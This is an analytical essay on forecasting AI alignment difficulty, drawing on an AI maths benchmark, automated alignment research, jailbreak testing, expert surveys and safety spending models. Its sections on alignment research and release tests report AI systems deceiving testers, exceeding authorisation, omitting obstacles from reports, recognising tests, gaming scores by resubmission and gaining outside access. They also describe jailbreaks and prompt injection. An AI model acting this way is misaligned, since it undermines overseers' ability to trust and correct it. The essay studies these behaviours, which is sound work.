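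Alternatively, each conjecture might get the same amount of work every year because the number of conjectures grew as fast as the number of mathematicians. If each year of a mathematician's work has the same small chance of success, each conjecture again has a 1% chance of being solved each year.

Now apply these to a new problem on which effort grows 25% a year for ten years:

| Assumption | Chance of a solution in ten years |
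|---|---|
| The rate stays at 0.01 a year, whatever the effort | 10% |
| Each unit of work has a constant chance, and yearly work starts at a typical conjecture's level | 31% |
| Each doubling of cumulative effort has the same chance (Pareto, α = 0.5) | 67% |

All three assumptions about how success depends on effort are compatible with an average wait of 100 years, but their answers for a fast-growing field differ by a factor of almost seven. Applying the historical rate to such a field therefore requires choosing one of them. To choose, a forecaster would need records of the effort that went into each problem, including the ones that remain unsolved.

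### A test with a fixed budget

Such records now exist for AI systems working on mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models the same 68 open conjectures, with one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester, not the economist Nicholas Bloom. Thomas Bloom chose the 68 from the 652 questions that were open in August 2026 on his website, which catalogues questions posed or popularised by Paul Erdős.

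Each model worked alone, without internet access, for up to 72 hours. It could use calculation software and a library of older mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The checker accepts only a complete proof of the exact statement, so people don't have to argue about whether a problem counts as solved.

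GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Epoch AI tested before its release, solved two of the 68. It disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs for $218 and proved one about prime factors for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Unlike growth records, the Erdős test gives a forecaster an estimate close to F, the formula's term for where the threshold lies. It measures the share of a defined set of problems whose difficulty is below $300 of a particular model's work, which is 3% for GPT-6 Astra. The test is small, so treating its 68 problems as a random sample of similar problems gives a 95% range of about 0.4% to 10%.

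An accounting mistake provided a second point on the curve. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated its costs using an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, so the failed attempts had used $545 to $572 each. With that larger budget, the model solved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the official score. The model therefore solved 3% of the problems for less than $300 each and 4% for less than about $550 each.

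The same information about failures is usually missing when companies announce results. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and claimed at least 372 solutions in October, a success rate of about 9%. Only 127 of the solutions, or about 3% of the problems, came with computer-checked proofs. OpenAI didn't release the problems the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can see whether it solved the easier ones. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost of a result at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, but gives no figure for the failures.

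### Luck and difficulty

Adamczewski and Bloom also let GPT-6 Astra try many of the problems again, with larger budgets and some changes to its tools. It solved five of the 68 at least once. These attempts were less systematic than the main test, but they help to separate luck from difficulty. The table includes the attempts from the main test.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
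|---|---|---|---|
| Number 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Number 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Number 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Number 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Number 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

If every attempt on every problem had the same chance of success, that chance would be 14 in 192, or about 7%. The probability of six successes in six attempts would then be less than one in a million. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between problems, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of fixed difficulties.

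However, the model is not exactly right. The cost of solving number 74 varied almost sixfold between attempts, and some attempts on the last three problems failed while others succeeded. Different budgets and tools explain part of this variation. Luck also matters for problems near the limit of what an AI model can do, and a second attempt at these is worth paying for.

The main run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. Spending rose about elevenfold, or 3.5 doublings, so each doubling added less than one solution on average. The extra money paid for both longer attempts and repeated ones, so we can't tell from these totals which was the better use of it. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest testing this by measuring how the number of solutions increases with the budget and the number of attempts.

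The age of a problem was a poor guide to the cost of solving it. Erdős posed problem number 1 in 1931 and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how tightly one can pack whole numbers if no two groups of them may have the same sum. People had failed to solve it for 95 years, but GPT-6 Astra found a counterexample after 27 hours of work, at a cost of $405.

### When the rate changes

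The test results were out of date within two months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. OpenAI's October release had solved many of them at once. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 a year, the expected number of solutions among 68 conjectures in three months is about 0.2, about a hundredth of the 17 listed.

The most famous open conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, may also have been proved in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's Claude models. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) reports that the problem had been open for 167 years and that the proof is so long that mathematicians will need time to check it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something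 More Important?* reports that other people soon confirmed that the Lean code compiles. At the rate AI Impacts estimated, the chance of a proof in 2026 was about 0.6%.

A critic raised this problem in New Scientist in 2011, arguing that the waiting times of past conjectures can't predict future ones because the number of mathematicians and their tools keep changing. The critic was right that the rate could change, but nobody in 2011 could have calculated by how much. The Erdős test is also better at detecting such changes, because an organisation can repeat it whenever a new model appears, while a list of waiting times takes decades to show that the rate has risen.

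The test can't predict the next change, though. In August, GPT-6 Astra's results would have supported a forecast that most of the 68 would stay open for a long time, since 172 attempts on 56 of them had failed. Those failures measured the difficulty for one model at one time. To estimate the chance of a solution by a particular date, a forecaster would also need to predict how much better the next models would be, which is again a growth forecast.

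### How the choice of problems limits the result

A success rate from a test like this applies to similar problems. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. He describes the choice as personal and subjective. He set no upper limit on difficulty, so some problems may be far beyond any model.

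Other selections of problems have given very different success rates. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The statements included variants and parts of problems, and the system unambiguously solved only four problems. In the second round of another project, First Proof, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on each of seven problems out of ten. Those problems came from mathematicians who had already found short proofs but not published them, so everybody knew that short proofs existed. The AI systems also differed between the projects, but the gap between 2.5% and 70% shows how much the selection of problems can matter.

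Including only open problems also removes the easiest ones. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimates that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. If those problems had stayed in the set, the share solved would have been between 7% and 10%, compared with the official 3%. Nobody knows how much those earlier solutions cost, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a success rate measured only on problems that nobody has solved yet will always make the next one look harder than it would have looked at the start. A forecaster considering an open safety problem is also dealing with one that nobody has solved yet, so the 3% figure may be the better comparison.

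The problems also aren't independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Bloom thinks one idea could settle all seven, though this would be surprising. Three others are rival answers to one question about colouring the plane, so proving any one would disprove the other two. The test therefore provides less information than 68 independent problems would, and the true uncertainty is wider than the range from 0.4% to 10%.

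To succeed in the test, a model must also write its proof in Lean, and the Lean version can be much longer than the proof on paper. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, the proof took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because a result it relied on wasn't yet in the Lean library. A model with the right idea may run out of money before it finishes the Lean proof. The score may therefore understate how many problems the model could solve on paper.

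The test gives no credit for partial progress, even for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often regard as the final word on it. This matches the assumption that success is all-or-nothing, but it is not evidence for that assumption because the test has it built in.

Because a disproof counts as a success, the test also ensures that enough effort can resolve any conjecture, unless the axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. Another Epoch AI benchmark asks for concrete objects such as graphs, and an estimated 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution in the required form. This is one of the few published estimates of q in the formula, but it is based on judgement and covers only a particular kind of mathematics.

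Two of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions were disproofs. A disproof settles a mathematician's question, but a company that wants a safe AI system by a certain date would still need another safety method if one were proved unworkable.

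## Evidence from alignment research and expert judgement

A computer can check whether a proof settles one of Erdős's conjectures, but nobody has a similar check for alignment. However, researchers can measure particular kinds of bad behaviour in AI systems, and in 2026 some recorded how those measures improved with more work. Records like these might give an estimate of the slope b.

### Automated research on ten failures

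Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of failure in a project at Anthropic. Some are familiar from chatbots, such as inventing facts, agreeing with a user's mistakes (sycophancy) and helping with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks). Deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants) are closer to what people fear from advanced AI. The other four are social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document.

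For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model that showed it and had five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to fix it. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. It then saw the score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If a model is honest in 40% of test cases and training raises that to 70%, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents maximised the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement.

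For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The size of the improvement varied a lot. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, but for sycophancy their best method closed only 26%. The models also became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, and the check on general ability was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

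Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose training methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each of 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and excluding the compute used to train the models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

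The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores partly reflects luck. The attempts also weren't independent trials of the kind counted in Davidson's model. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of the same approach. On jailbreaks, starting five agents from five different human ideas made the search more varied, but only for about 20 methods.

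### What more effort achieved

Two longer runs come closest to a growth record for safety research, because Chen and colleagues reported both the time spent and the improvement. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. An AI auditor held 548 difficult conversations with every new version. The score combined the number of behaviours that improved with the size of the improvements, so a score of 20 could mean that the gap closed by a fifth for all ten behaviours.

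| Time spent searching | Best score, GLM-4-32B | Best score, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

For the first model, each doubling of search time added about 1.6 points on average over the week, so b is about 2.4 points. A logarithmic curve describes this model's progress tolerably well, although the gain per doubling ranged from 0.7 to 2.8 points. The curve describes the second model poorly, because that model gained about 4.5 points per doubling on the first day and 12 per doubling over the next two days, and then stopped improving.

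Even two similar searches, with the same agents and scoring method, produced quite different slopes. Extending either slope is also risky. At 1.6 points per doubling, raising the first model's score from 21.6 to 50 would take over 100,000 times as much search, but a single new technique might do it much sooner.

An experiment on sycophancy shows how much a technique can matter. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though this run tried more methods than any other. Allowing one more technique, which trains a model to stay close to a reference copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. A record of the first run wouldn't have predicted the fourfold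 increase from allowing one more technique.

The output measure can also overstate progress on safety. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection test, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and it widened the gap on a third by 12%. The model had learned to pass the test without becoming much safer. On two of the jailbreak tests, agents could get high scores with methods that also made the model refuse harmless requests.

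Using several tests helps, but only up to a point. Chen and colleagues took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the agents' rankings and had the resulting models independently audited on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a model from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winners were therefore about as safe in the audit as the models from the middle of the ranking.

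Chen and colleagues give three possible reasons for the apparent flattening. The tests may be unable to teach anything more, the small models may have reached their limit, or the returns may be logarithmic and only look flat on a linear scale. They say their data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the shape of the curve is still uncertain even though the study measured both ends of it.

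The study covers failures that people have already described and built tests for. Chen and colleagues first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title includes the term "well-characterized" and fits the results better.

An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), studied scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are smarter than their supervisors. Researchers study this problem by having a weak model train a stronger one and measuring how much of the performance gap the stronger model recovers. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of work. Few people would claim that scalable oversight is 97% solved,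 even though the score can hardly rise further.

### Safety measures over time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to break the safeguards that stop AI models from giving harmful answers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts needed 40 times longer to find a way round one model's biological-misuse safeguards than those of a model released six months earlier. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours.

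To calculate b from this, we would also need to know how much more the developer had spent on safeguards, which companies don't usually publish. If cumulative effort doubled between the two models, b is about 5.3, in units of the natural logarithm of time, and if it grew tenfold, b is 1.6. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and AISI found the increase only for certain models and kinds of request.

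The threshold for solving the problem is also unclear. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. If the time needed to find one rose another 40-fold, it would go from several hours to several working weeks. That might stop a casual attacker but not a government.

Developers also compare one release with the next. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased across its released models, and hypothesises that better training environments caused the decrease. Neither company's figures measure how much safety research the improvement took, so b can't be estimated from them either. Progress hasn't been steady, since OpenAI's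 next model after GPT-6 Astra behaved worse in some tests.

### Does the first attempt have to work?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument from *AGI Ruin* that alignment has to work on the first critical try. They compare a very capable AI system to a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs after launch. All the testing happens beforehand, on systems too weak to overpower people, so a method could pass every test and still fail on the first system strong enough to do so.

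The usual reply is that people can still learn a lot before a single decisive attempt. Engineers land probes on other planets after testing the parts on Earth. AI systems have already deceived users and broken into other people's computers while they were too weak to do irreversible damage, and developers have used those cases to improve training. If capabilities rise gradually, the last system that people can safely test will be only a little weaker than the first dangerous one.

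Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a small difference in capability is enough if it changes what a system can get away with. A bank clerk who would steal only if certain of escaping looks honest until the cameras fail. The disagreement is about how well behaviour under supervision predicts behaviour without it, and experiments on models that can't escape supervision give only indirect evidence about that.

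The number of attempts has a large effect on the chance of success. Suppose each attempt to align a very capable system has an independent 40% chance of working. If developers could survive two failures, their chance of success would be 78%, compared with 40% if only the first attempt counted. The formula for P has a threshold but no term for the number of attempts, so a modeller who thinks developers will get several would need to add that term.

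Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, alignment takes a great deal of scientific work, but people can manage it in time. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and the right response is to prevent the development of very advanced AI. Anthropic argued that since nobody knew which scenario was true, it should do research that would help in several of them and try to find out.

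The three cases in Anthropic's essay fit into the formula. The essay gave no probabilities for them, but suppose the easy case has a probability of 30%, the intermediate case 50% and the impossible case 20%. If a research programme has a 30% chance of success in the intermediate case, the overall chance of success is 30% + 0.5 × 30%, or 45%. Extra work matters only in the intermediate case, so if doubling the effort adds 7 percentage points there, it adds 3.5 points overall.

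The weakness of this approach, as the essay itself pointed out, is that a very hard problem may look easy until AI systems become powerful. Good results on today's models then do little to distinguish the easy case from the impossible one. Suppose 9 in 10 easy worlds and 8 in 10 impossible worlds would produce the results that Chen and colleagues found. Those results would raise the odds of the easy case over the impossible one only from 1.5 to about 1.7.

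Anthropic's recent statements sound most like the intermediate case. Its researchers think agents may soon automate work on well-understood failures. But Anthropic admits that it's still hard to identify a model's most worrying behaviour before release, and Amodei has called for slower development.

Other people treat safety as a matter of degree. On this view, there is no single moment when someone solves alignment. Each new model carries some risk, and developers try to keep that risk low enough. The best argument for this view is that most safety engineering works this way. Flying, for example, became very safe without any single solution, as investigators learned from each crash.

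If the view is right, we should add up the risks of successive releases. Suppose the first carries a 0.4% risk of catastrophe. If better safety work halves the risk with each release, the total for all future releases is about 0.8%. If growing capabilities cancel out the safety work, each release still carries a 0.4% risk, and the total reaches about 10% after 25 releases. A slope would be much more useful here than in a threshold model, because every improvement reduces the total risk.

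One reply is that aviation could recover from its crashes. Reducing risk gradually depends on learning from failures, so it works only while failures are small enough to learn from. Both views may be right at different times, with safety improving gradually until AI systems become so capable that a single failure could be impossible to recover from.

### Passing a release test

Developers who treat safety as a matter of degree still have to decide whether to release each model, and a release standard sets a threshold on a continuous measure. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,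 said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

The bar has several parts, and a model can get better on one while getting worse on another. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than before to give up when a task became hard. That improvement may be related to the problem, since a more persistent model has more reason to ignore a restriction that blocks it.

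OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after abandoning that model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. A forecaster could use records like this, which include a known bar, a failure and a later success. With enough cases, one could estimate how long a developer usually takes to fix a model that fails.

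That would be an estimate of how long it takes to pass OpenAI's tests, and passing them doesn't show that OpenAI has solved alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. People set the standard and can change it, and Jain described safety as involving a trade-off.

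Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety if the test misses more unsafe models. Suppose 60% of the models that a company tests are safe enough, and its tests pass 95% of those and 20% of the rest. A model that passes then has an 88% probability of being safe enough. If unsafe models learn to recognise tests and 60% of them pass, that probability falls to 70%, even though the pass mark hasn't changed.

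Repeated testing makes this worse. If a company keeps revising an unsafe model, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing the safety test, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 67%. Chen and colleagues saw a simple form of this among their agents. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score through random variation.

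Real tests have missed serious problems. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which models under test gained access to outside systems. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, to see whether the model breaks the rules. These tests should catch the same problem if it recurs, but they may miss a different one.

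In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that if AI agents do most of the alignment work, agents and people may make systematic errors that neither can detect, and then become confident in a method that doesn't work. If the agents failed to find a solution, people would at least know it. Bowkis and colleagues think such errors could happen even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, because alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge.

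If researchers can mistake a failed method for a solution, they may stop working on a problem too early. Cotton-Barratt's model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that researchers solve a problem once their effort reaches its difficulty. If they have a 50% chance of finding a method that seems to work, and 80% of such methods really do, their chance of success is only 40%.

### What experts estimate

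A more direct approach is to ask AI researchers how hard alignment is. In the largest such survey, in late 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The answers therefore predate most of the systems discussed here. Respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of the alignment problem and said how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. About 57% chose "harder" or "much harder".

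That answer is less informative than it seems because other AI problems have taken anywhere from a few months to several decades to solve, and the question didn't specify which ones to compare with. Someone could think alignment is harder than most problems and still expect people to solve it within five years.

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. A different group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording. They also combine the difficulty of alignment with guesses about how soon AI will arrive and how hard people will work on safety, so a single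 number doesn't show how much each contributes.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did separate them in a 2021 report on whether AI systems would seek power. He put a 40% probability on alignment being much harder than building misaligned systems that are still attractive to use, assuming such systems were feasible by 2070 and people had strong incentives to build them. This estimate covers relative difficulty but not how much research would close the difference, so a funder can't use it to predict what another thousand researchers would achieve.

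In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under several levels of political will. With an international agreement that allowed about ten years of slower development, he put the risk at about 7%. With strong support from the American government and a lead of one to three years, it was about 13%. If the leading company alone was willing to use its months-long lead for safety work, the risk was about 20%, and if the company wasn't willing, it was about 45%.

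These numbers give a rough success curve. Suppose developers have ten years in the first case, two years in the second and six months in the third. The risk then falls by about 3 percentage points for each doubling of time, which is close to logarithmic returns. But the cases also differ in how well governments and companies cooperate, so time may not explain all of the difference in risk. The drop from 45% to 20% is much larger than the others and comes mainly from the company's willingness to act.

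These are Greenblatt's personal judgements rather than calculations from a record of past problems, but some spending models, including Gan's, depend on numbers of this kind.

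## AI safety spending models and the source of their numbers

Funders have to set budgets long before anyone knows how hard alignment is, so several researchers have built models to find the best plan. Each model needs a success curve, which gives the chance of success for a given amount of money or time. Four such models use four different curves, and none of these curves, or their steepness, comes from the growth studies of chips, crops and medicine.

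### An S-shaped curve with forty inputs

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how quickly philanthropists should spend the money set aside for reducing the risks of AGI. They estimated that philanthropists were spending at most 3% of this money a year.

In their model a single funder divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both purchases have diminishing returns. The funder's stock of research grows each year by that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget buys only 23% more research. The research also loses 3% of its value a year as AI systems change, and influence fades much faster. Cook and Corlouer combine the two stocks into one number, preparedness, which they call S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that things go well is

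1 / (1 + exp(−l × (S − S_0)))

where S_0 is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance and l sets how steep the curve is. The curve is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to 100%. It amounts to a belief about the success threshold, which most likely lies near S_0 and could lie some way to either side.

Cook, who chose the inputs, guessed that the chance of success would be 10% if AGI arrived that year, and set l at 0.15. Each extra unit of preparedness then multiplies the odds of success by about 1.16. Raising the chance from 10% to 50% takes about 15 units, and raising it from 10% to 90% takes about 29. Cook and Corlouer describe the units as semi-arbitrary, so the 0.15 can't be interpreted until someone decides how much research makes up one unit.

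Users can set around 40 parameters. Cook said he had thought about each of his own values for "at least five minutes", sometimes no more, and that Corlouer didn't necessarily endorse them. He based a few on records, taking the size of the fund from published estimates of donors' wealth and the starting stock of research from past grants. The wealth estimates turned out to be misleading, because more than half of the wealth he counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies collapsed a few weeks after the essay came out.

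Cook's power of 0.3 is a guess, with a 90% range from 0.1 to 0.6. He suggested estimating it from citations, votes on a research forum or judgements of researchers' output, and didn't mention growth studies. His value is close to the figure for the whole American economy, where productivity has risen roughly as cumulative research effort to the power 0.29 (one divided by the β of 3.4). But Cook's power applies to each year's spending separately, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't support either number.

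Cook and Corlouer also calculated how the result changes with the size of the fund, which they put at $4 billion:

| Size of the fund | Chance of success | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% | |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 1.3 points |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 4.8 points |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 22.5 points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 35.1 points |

The probabilities include a discount of 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work pointless. Under logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in funding would add the same number of percentage points, but here the last increase adds 27 times as much as the first. This is partly because the curve is S-shaped and a small fund never gets past its flat left end. The best strategy also changes with the amount of money. A funder with little money does better to save and invest until the steep part of the curve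 is within reach, while one with a lot does better to spend quickly.

The best rate of spending depends heavily on the inputs. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030 and safety is hard, the funder should spend about 35% of the fund a year in the first decade. If the even chance comes in 2050 instead, the best rate is roughly 5% to 6.5%. With Cook's own inputs, the chance of success rises by about a third if the funder gets six months' warning of AGI and can spend a tenth of the remaining money in that time. Cook and Corlouer think their biggest omission is research that other people pay for. If there is a lot of it, the problem might be solved whatever the funder does.

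They also tell users to leave out the cases where AGI would go well or badly regardless of effort, and to enter only their beliefs about the remaining cases, because the excluded cases don't change the best spending schedule. That is correct for a funder who has already committed the money to AI. It doesn't help a funder choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because a 20% chance that the problem has no solution lowers the value of the whole programme.

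### A log-normal requirement

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens examines whether people who expect AGI soon should spend faster. His model has only six inputs. A group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Humanity survives if the total spent before AGI arrives reaches the amount the problem requires. Afterwards, the donors get value proportional to the logarithm of their remaining money.

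Dickens assumes that the required amount of spending follows a log-normal distribution. The success curve gives the probability that this amount is no larger than the total spent. The curve is also S-shaped, but on a scale where each doubling of spending takes up the same width.

Suppose the median requirement is $10 billion and the natural logarithm of the requirement has a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 7.4 of the median. Spending $1 billion gives a 12% chance of success, $10 billion gives 50% and $100 billion gives 88%. A doubling from $1 billion adds about 9 points, a doubling from $10 billion adds 14 and a doubling from $100 billion adds 6. Under Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform distribution, every doubling within the range would add the same amount. Both models treat difficulty as uncertain by orders of magnitude, but in Dickens's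 model a doubling adds the most when it takes spending past the median.

These dollar figures are only an illustration, because Dickens's essay doesn't give the median requirement or its spread. It does report the results. If the median date of AGI is 2050, which he took from a review of surveys by AI Impacts, the donors should spend at most about 3% of their capital a year. If the median is a decade away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years.

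In an early draft of Dickens's model, the donors cared only about preventing extinction, and they spent a much larger share of their money each decade than in the final version, sometimes all of it. Dickens worried that this assumption made the answer trivial, since people with only one thing to buy will obviously buy a lot of it, so he changed it. The donors in the final version still spend faster when AGI is near, but the difference between the two versions shows that the level of spending depends on what else the money could do.

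The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which Dickens calls unrealistic. When a reader asked about people instead of money, he tried a version in which the field has 1% of the labour it needs and can grow its workforce by 20% a year. With AGI expected around 2050, the best plan was to only recruit and train until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

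### A share of the whole economy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) asked how much a country, rather than a group of donors, should spend. Jones, a Stanford economist, developed the growth equation that Davidson used and co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" with Bloom. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

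In his model, AI may cause human extinction once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If each of N people spends x a year on prevention, the risk is

(1 − φ)δ_0 + φδ_0 × exp(−αNx)

where δ_0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. Since α is hard to picture, Jones sets it through another number, ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if people spent one full year's GDP on prevention. With ξ at 0.5, one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk and two years' GDP remove three quarters. The hazard in Gan's model halves in much the same way, but Jones's risk can't fall below a floor of (1 − φ)δ_0, so in his model some danger remains however much people spend.

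Jones's baseline has a 1% risk of extinction, half of it removable, a ξ of 0.5, and a value of $10 million per life, about what American agencies use. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, optimal spending falls to 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn evenly from ranges: the risk between 0 and 2%, φ between 0 and 1, and ξ between 0 and 0.99. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

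Jones gives no data source for φ or ξ. For the extinction risk he cites the survey by Grace and her colleagues, but he uses values well below its medians to be conservative. The paper doesn't cite his own study of research productivity, although that study was about the effectiveness of research spending.

The growth data could have changed the shape of Jones's curve. In his model, equal amounts of money remove equal fractions of the remaining removable risk, as if safety knowledge grew in proportion to total spending. Suppose knowledge instead grew with cumulative effort to the power 0.29, as productivity has in the whole economy, and one year's GDP still removed half of the removable risk. The first tenth of a year's GDP would then remove about 30% of that risk, compared with 7% in Jones's version, and the next year and a half of GDP would remove much less than he assumes. The growth data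 don't measure how much risk one year's GDP removes, so the figure of half would still need another source.

The field's record could provide little evidence about ξ, which describes the effect of spending on the scale of an entire economy. By Cook and Corlouer's count, Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk up to October 2022 came to $243.5 million, about a hundred-thousandth of a year's American GDP.

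The answer also depends on the probability distribution chosen for ξ. With the other inputs at their baseline, Jones's formula gives zero as the best spending whenever ξ is below about 0.15. If ξ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.99, the chance of that is 15%. Someone who can't guess ξ's order of magnitude might instead give equal weight to each doubling between 0.001 and 0.99, which raises the chance to about 73%. The paper gives no reason to prefer either distribution.

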